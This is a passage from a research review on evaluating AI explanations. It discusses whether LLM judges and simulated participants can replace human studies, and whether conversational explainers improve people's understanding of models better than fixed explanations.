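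Without explanations, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. With a plain justification they rejected 29.7%, and with step-by-step reasoning 28.6%. Arguments written with deliberate persuasion techniques had about the same effect (29.9%), so an explanation only had to be plausible to make the judges reject fewer wrong answers. They also rejected fewer correct answers, with the rate falling from 23.3% to 12.6% for plain justifications.

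Cai and colleagues separate two possible effects. If $z$ converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, then

$$d' = z(R_{\text{wrong}}) - z(R_{\text{right}}), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(R_{\text{wrong}}) + z(R_{\text{right}})\big],$$

where $R_{\text{wrong}}$ and $R_{\text{right}}$ are the shares of wrong and right answers that a judge rejects. $d'$ measures how well the judge tells wrong answers from right ones, and a lower $c$ means that it accepts answers more readily. Applied to the average rates for plain justifications, the formulas give a $d'$ of 0.54 without explanations and 0.61 with them, which is almost no change. $c$ falls from −0.46 to −0.84. The explanations mostly made the judges more lenient.

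This barely showed in overall accuracy, which fell by less than 2 points because accepting more correct answers made up for accepting more wrong ones. Empty explanations did not make the judges more lenient, and explanations taken from other questions made them much stricter, so an explanation made them more lenient only if its content supported the answer.

In the main test, two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers with explanations than without them. Even on a set of easy questions, which the judges themselves answered correctly 93.2% of the time, persuasive explanations lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. Telling judges to be conservative, or to solve the question before judging, helped on average but not with every model.

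People are also vulnerable to plausible explanations, so a lenient judge might help predict which explanations will fool them, if the same explanations fool both. Cai and colleagues did not test whether they do. A lenient judge is no use for deciding which explainer is best, however, because it rewards explanations for sounding right.

### What would justify the substitution

A machine recipient is most useful for shortening a long list of explainers before testing the remaining ones with people. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI (2022)*, a survey of user studies, concludes that going further is not yet realistic, because cognitive biases and other factors also affect people's decisions. A poor result from a well-trained program is usually more informative than a good one. If an agent can't find anything useful in a thousand explained examples, a person who sees 16 probably won't either.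 The exception is when the person has knowledge the program lacks. With one rationalizer on SNLI, people recovered 79.25% of the decisions and the linear recipient only 71.5%.

Machines are also suitable for finding faults that don't depend on the reader. For example, it took no human participants to discover that a bare class name could win a test with hidden names. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) proposes another modest use, in which researchers read the reasoning of 50 simulated participants to check whether they interpret a survey question as intended, then ask real people the question.

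None of this shows that if a machine understands an explanation, laypeople will too. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) rejects replacing human participants in general, calling it fundamentally untenable. That may be too strong for a narrow task such as predicting a classifier's decisions, where researchers can check whether the substitute works.

To check properly whether a machine can stand in for laypeople, experimenters would have to give both the same test, with the same instructions and the same access to explanations. The test should cover perhaps a dozen explainers, including one that highlights words at random, one known to leak the answer, and one trained to do well with the machine. They would then compare how the explainers ranked with people and with the machine, and see whether the machine's results missed any explanation that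 made people do worse.

This would take a fairly large but feasible study. Suppose people are right about 70% of the time and the experimenters want an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two explainers. They would need roughly 1,300 answers per explainer, or 44 people giving 30 answers each. Testing a dozen explainers would take about 530 people, and somewhat more in practice because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. That is still fewer than Colin and colleagues recruited, and other researchers could reuse the results for years.

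They would also need to repeat the comparison on a second task, because agreement on one task may not carry over to another. Treviso and Martins' linear recipient ranked the explainers almost exactly as people did on IMDB. On SNLI, however, it ranked the jointly trained explainer first, even though people recovered the fewest decisions from that explainer.

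## Does conversation explain better than a fixed explanation?

In most of the experiments so far, people got a fixed explanation and couldn't ask about it. If people build understanding by asking questions, a conversational explainer should help them more than a heatmap or a page of text. Experiments since 2022 have tested this in several ways, with mixed results.

### Questions for an expert

*May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023) reports one of the clearest gains from conversation. Its 120 participants, students and staff at a university in Singapore, saw saliency maps from either LIME or Grad-CAM. Half of them then typed questions to what they believed was an AI system, but a machine-learning expert wrote the replies. The other half spent 15 minutes, the average length of a conversation, reading about the same explanation on their own.

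Everyone took the same test before and after. For each of five photographs, they saw maps from three networks that had all made the same prediction, and they had to pick the network that would be most accurate on new images. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

| | LIME, before | LIME, after | Grad-CAM, before | Grad-CAM, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 38% | 53% | 82% | 92% |
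| Reading | 37% | 40% | 81% | 79% |

This is good evidence that talking to an expert beats rereading, but weaker evidence for conversation itself, because the experts also told people things that weren't on the page. Only 16 of the 397 questions were about how to read the picture, while 186 were about what explanation methods are and how they work, and 85 were about basic machine learning. Several people thought a heatmap recorded temperature, and one asked how the model could "figure out the heat since the animal isn't generating heat". Others thought LIME was the classifier.

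One more sentence in the fixed explanation would have cleared up the confusion about temperature. Zhang and colleagues reply that they often failed to anticipate what people would ask, which is a real argument for conversation. But once researchers have collected the questions, they can add the answers to the fixed explanation for everyone else.

The experimenters chose photographs for which the better network had the more reasonable-looking map, so participants could do well on the test by learning what a reasonable map looks like. Relying on that would mislead them about a bad model whose maps look good.

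### Finding an answer and learning one

Slack and colleagues had 45 healthcare workers and 13 machine-learning professionals answer five questions with TalkToModel and five with a dashboard. A typical question was whether glucose mattered more than age to the prediction for a particular patient. Counting "could not determine" as wrong, the healthcare workers answered about 79% of questions correctly with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard, and the professionals answered 94% and 46% correctly. The median answer took 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 with the dashboard.

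The professionals' poor results with the dashboard suggest that people struggled to find the answers, not to understand them. Nearly half of the healthcare workers' mistakes on the dashboard came from two questions about the most important features for one patient. To answer these, they had to open the right tab, select the patient and then rank the features.

*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026), a small comparison from October, found a similar problem. Five people with healthcare backgrounds used a chat assistant and a dashboard for the same heart disease model. When asked which feature contributed most to one patient's prediction, four of the five answered correctly with the chat assistant. With the dashboard, all five named the feature that mattered most across *all* patients, which the dashboard displayed next to the patient's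 own results. Two of them noted that they weren't sure whether the question meant the one patient or all patients.

So a layperson who wants a fact about a model is probably better off using the chat, but neither study tested what people knew when they no longer had the tool.

*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of explaining a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants first guessed the model's predictions for a set of people, then studied explanations of similar cases, then guessed again for the original set without help. One group studied a written report that answered seven kinds of question about each case. The other group got the same answers in a chat window by clicking on the questions they wanted to ask.

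The group that chose its questions predicted the model better afterwards (p = .004). Based on the test statistic, a random member of this group would outscore a random member of the other about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. This is the best evidence that an interactive format helps people learn about a model, because both groups had access to the same information.

The analysis covers only 107 of the 200 people recruited, and one of the exclusions is a concern. Mindlin and colleagues had added a meaningless attribute called "Work Life Balance", which the explanations always ranked last, and they removed participants who cited it to justify their final answers. This screens out inattentive people, but it also removes people who had not learned from the explanations. The two groups ended up almost equal in size, which is reassuring, but the exclusions could still have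 favoured one of them.

### Questions an explanation cannot answer

Conversation might also help people notice that they have misread an explanation. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) first interviewed nine laypeople about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. One of the explanations was a set of curves, each showing how an applicant's score would change if one feature changed while the rest stayed the same. All nine tried to work out from the curves which features had mattered most to the current score, often by looking for the steepest curve. But a steep curve shows that the score would change sharply if the feature changed, which doesn't measure how much the feature's present value contributed to the score.

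Four people made a similar mistake with a feature importance chart. They saw that a feature had lowered the score and concluded that the applicant should increase that feature's value, which could easily make things worse.

Showing people more explanations didn't reliably correct such mistakes. When the interviewees next saw all the explanations side by side, some used one to confirm their misreading of another. They then tried an ordinary conversational explainer, which answered each question with whichever explanation suited it. One person read its correct answer about feature importance and still insisted on using the curves to rank features. The chatbot hadn't explained what was wrong with using the curves that way.

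The Explanation Navigator, which Xuan and colleagues published in September, adds that missing step. It relies on a set of notes, written in advance, that record what each kind of explanation is for, how a program produces it, and what nobody can conclude from it. Suppose an applicant looking at the curves asks which feature matters most:

1. A language model identifies what the applicant wants to know, in this case a ranking of features.
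2. It compares this with the notes on the curves and finds that they can't provide a ranking.
3. It tells the applicant so, and explains that each curve varies one feature while holding the others fixed.
4. It selects an explanation that does rank features, runs the program that computes it, and explains why this one answers the question.

If the curves can answer the question, the system simply answers it.

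Xuan and colleagues tested this with 316 people online. One group saw an explanation with a short note on what it shows. A second group could also question a version of the system that stopped after step 3 ("scope disclosure"), and a third group used the full Navigator. Both conversational groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about explanations for two new applicants, without the chatbot. Four of these questions were answerable from the explanation, and for the other six the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

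| Questions | Explanation only | Scope disclosure | Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance, answerable | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Feature importance, unanswerable | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves, unanswerable | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

On answerable questions about the curves, the Navigator raised accuracy by 13.4 points over the explanation alone and did not differ significantly from scope disclosure. (The overall scores in the paper don't quite match these figures. For feature importance, the Navigator's is 76.0%, but four answerable and six unanswerable questions would give 71.6%.)

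The gains on unanswerable questions are large, and people weren't just choosing "cannot tell" more often, because that would have lowered their scores on the answerable ones. Step 4 also helped a lot, even though none of the test questions were about the information in the second explanation. Xuan and colleagues suggest that seeing a suitable explanation next to an unsuitable one makes the limits of the first explanation clearer.

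But the experiment doesn't show that people need a conversation to learn this. The notes included the mistakes from the interviews, and the test covered the same kinds of mistake. A printed list of things the curves can't show, with an example of a chart that does show them, might have worked just as well. The experiment included neither such a list nor an ordinary conversational explainer. The conversational groups also spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others.

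### When written answers do as well

*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, May 2026) compared conversation with good written help. The researchers trained a model to predict bicycle rentals, using too little data so that it made visible mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in high winds. Forty-two people with experience of making business decisions saw the model's predictions, charts of how each feature affected the predictions, and the true number of rentals. Half could ask a language model for help with the charts. The other half had a panel of written questions and answers, based on common questions from a pilot and the topics that the language model was meant to cover.

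Both kinds of help disappeared before the test.

| | Conversation | Written answers | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about how the model behaves | 0.50 | 0.47 | .63 |
| Questions about where it goes wrong | 0.34 | 0.31 | .55 |
| Average error in predicting rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 | .64 |

Conversation made no measurable difference. On the first measure, the groups differed by about a quarter of a question out of eight. Both groups predicted rentals better than the model, whose average error was 120.6, though this may be partly due to common sense about cycling.

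Kruschel and colleagues call these results preliminary but say a much larger sample probably wouldn't change them, because the observed difference is so small. That doesn't follow, because the reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval of very roughly −10 to +15 percentage points for the difference in model understanding. Conversation could therefore have helped considerably or done some harm. Participants also didn't use the help much. The full study will include a group with no help and a model that is harder to read.

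### Relying on the model too much

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, studied how people use a model's advice after discussing it. The 306 participants decided whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, then saw an AI's verdict and could change their minds. Some received only the verdict. Others could also explore five kinds of explanation through a dashboard, a scripted chat with buttons, or an open-ended chat with GPT-4.

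| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Language-model chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |
| Switched when they were wrong and the AI was right | 35% | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| Final decisions correct | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Average minutes spent | 22 | 34 | 52 | 62 |

The first row is worrying because people who began with the right answer almost always gave it up after chatting with the language model about a wrong verdict. They did significantly worse than people with the dashboard, who did worse than people with no explanations. A second scripted chat, which prompted people to compare the AI's reasons with their own, didn't solve the problem (26%).

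Following the AI did little harm in this experiment because the AI was right about 70% of the applicants. Someone who always followed it would have done better than any of the groups. The same habit would be much more harmful with a less accurate model, or for an applicant whom the model had wrongly turned down. The language-model chat was a later addition to the preregistered study.

The abstract reports that conversation gave people a better understanding of the AI than the dashboard did, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the one objective measure of understanding, the language-model group scored significantly worse than the other groups that received explanations. But that measure is poor because it compares the three features people used for their own decisions with the features that mattered most to the AI, so someone who understood the AI but disagreed with it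 would score badly.

### Felt and tested understanding

He and colleagues think interactive explanations encourage an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how something works much better than they do. People's sense of how well they understood the AI did not differ significantly between the interfaces, so the experiment doesn't show that chat strengthens the illusion. But people who felt they understood the AI better tended to over-rely on it more.

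Other studies also found that felt understanding differed from measured understanding, though not always in the same direction. Before any conversation, Zhang and colleagues' participants rated their understanding of LIME and Grad-CAM about equally, at just over 4 on a seven-point scale, although they scored less than 40% with one and more than 80% with the other. Conversation then raised felt understanding by about 1.3 points for both. By contrast, Mindlin and colleagues found that people who chose their own questions predicted the model better but didn't feel that they understood it any better. The participants who improved most had asked more often what would happen if one attribute changed, yet they rated those answers among the least useful.

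In Barbu and colleagues' comparison, people typically rated their understanding two points higher (out of five) with the chat assistant than with the dashboard. But when asked to describe the model making the predictions, which was a small decision tree, one of the five participants named Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the language model that ran the chat. This person could have had a satisfying conversation and still come away with beliefs about the wrong system. Five people are too few to show how common the mistake is. The study had recruited ten, but the researchers discarded half of the responses because of signs that the participants had used AI to answer or were otherwise just after the payment. Still, Zhang and colleagues' participants also confused the explainer with the classifier, so designers should expect the mistake. A chat window makes it easier to make because the user sees only the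 chatbot at work.

*Learning Through Dialogue* (Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka, 2026) suggests that explanations might raise people's confidence without raising their knowledge. It analysed 397 conversations in which a language model discussed political subjects such as crime and unemployment with 152 people, who took a test and rated their confidence before and after. When the model devoted more of its replies to explanation, people's confidence rose more, but their knowledge didn't; the link with knowledge was negative, though not statistically significant. Longer conversations were associated with larger gains in knowledge mainly among people who used more words such as "realize" and "understand".

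These are only correlations, because nobody varied how much the language model explained, and it may have explained more to people who were struggling. The conversations also weren't about a model's decisions. Still, an evaluation that measured only how confident people felt would have scored the wordier replies higher.

### What human explainers do

Designers often take human conversation as the standard for conversational explainers, but human explainers differ in what they choose to say. In *Bridging the Dual Nature*, Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues (2026) trained five student assistants to explain the board game Quarto! to 104 university students, without the game on the table. Some students heard mainly about the pieces and rules, others mainly about strategy and what makes the game interesting, and others an explanation that connected the two.

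The researchers tested comprehension (knowing that) and enabledness (knowing how) separately. They expected the account of the rules to improve comprehension and the account of strategy to improve enabledness, but the groups given these accounts did equally well on both. Students who heard the connected explanation applied what they had learned better than the other two groups combined (p = .030), but they didn't know more. The effect was modest, accounting for about 4.5% of the variation in scores, and would narrowly miss significance after a standard correction for testing two outcomes.

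If the result holds up, a conversational explainer should connect how a model works with what the user can do about it. For a rejected applicant, it would link "your debt lowered the score" to what would happen if they repaid some of it. Mindlin and colleagues' most successful participants seem to have made this connection themselves by asking first which attributes mattered most and then what would happen if one changed. But a written explanation could make the same connection. All of Terfloth and colleagues' students had a live conversation, so the experiment tested what to say rather than whether people need to be able to reply.

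### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement probably comes from what researchers compare conversation with. Conversation helped a lot in Zhang and colleagues' study, where readers otherwise had no answers to their questions, but made no clear difference in Kruschel and colleagues' study, where readers had answers to the most common questions without it.

Mindlin and colleagues' result seems to contradict this, because their written report contained every answer and still did worse than their "dialogue". But in that dialogue people clicked on prepared questions, which is close to what Kruschel and colleagues call fixed help. The two results are consistent if people benefit from choosing what to read next but gain little more from typing questions in their own words. I find this the most plausible reading, although the clicked answers were about the case on the screen, whereas Kruschel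 and colleagues' panel gave general advice on reading the charts.

Whether conversation explains better also depends on the outcome being measured. Its advantage is largest when people look up facts with the tool in front of them. The evidence is more mixed when they have to predict a model's behavior without help. When they decide whether to follow the model's advice, conversation can make them too willing to follow it. A system could do well on the first outcome and badly on the last, because fluent answers save time but also make the advice more persuasive.

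Another difference is who notices the misunderstanding. Most conversational explainers wait for the user to ask, which doesn't help someone who has confidently misread a chart. An expert can tell from a question about body heat that the person has misunderstood the heatmap, and the Navigator does something similar with its notes. But the Navigator can only do this after the user asks something, and participants in Kruschel and colleagues' study often didn't.

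The tasks also left different amounts of room for improvement. People already know that fewer people cycle in the rain, so they may not need much help understanding a model of bicycle rentals, but they have no such intuitions about how LIME works.

### Separating conversation from information

To test whether conversation itself helps, an experiment has to give all participants the same information but let only some of them ask questions. One way is to have the others read a transcript of someone else's conversation, so that they see every question and answer but can't ask their own.

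The explained model could score loan applications and have a few planted oddities, such as ignoring income above a certain level, so that common sense alone would often give the wrong prediction. Everyone would see the same first explanation, then spend 15 minutes in one of five conditions:

| Group | What they do | What it adds to the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading | Study the first explanation | A baseline |
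| Written answers | Choose from prepared answers, including what the explanation can't show | Good fixed help |
| Transcript | Read another participant's conversation | The information without the choice |
| Conversation | Ask the explainer anything | The choice of what to ask |
| Conversation with checks | Ask anything, but also make predictions that the explainer corrects | An explainer that looks for mistakes |

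Participants would take the test without access to the explainer. They would first rate how well they understood the model, then predict its decisions on inputs edited so that the planted oddities and common sense lead to different predictions. They would also answer questions that the first explanation doesn't give enough information to answer, and decide whether to accept a series of the model's decisions, half of them wrong. A second test a week later would measure what they remembered.

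If scores vary between people by about 20 percentage points, as they seem to have in Kruschel and colleagues' study, detecting a 5-point difference between two groups would take about 250 people per group, or 1,250 for a study with five groups. Such a study would be expensive, but not much larger than the biggest studies of saliency maps.

If people who have their own conversation do better than people who read a transcript, being able to ask questions helps in itself. If those two groups do equally well and both do better than people who reread the explanation, the benefit comes from the extra information, and a good set of written answers may provide most of it with less effort. If only the group with checks improves, explainers should shift some of their effort from answering questions to asking them. And if conversation makes people rate their own understanding higher and accept more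 wrong decisions, but doesn't improve their predictions, it is persuading them without teaching them much about the model.
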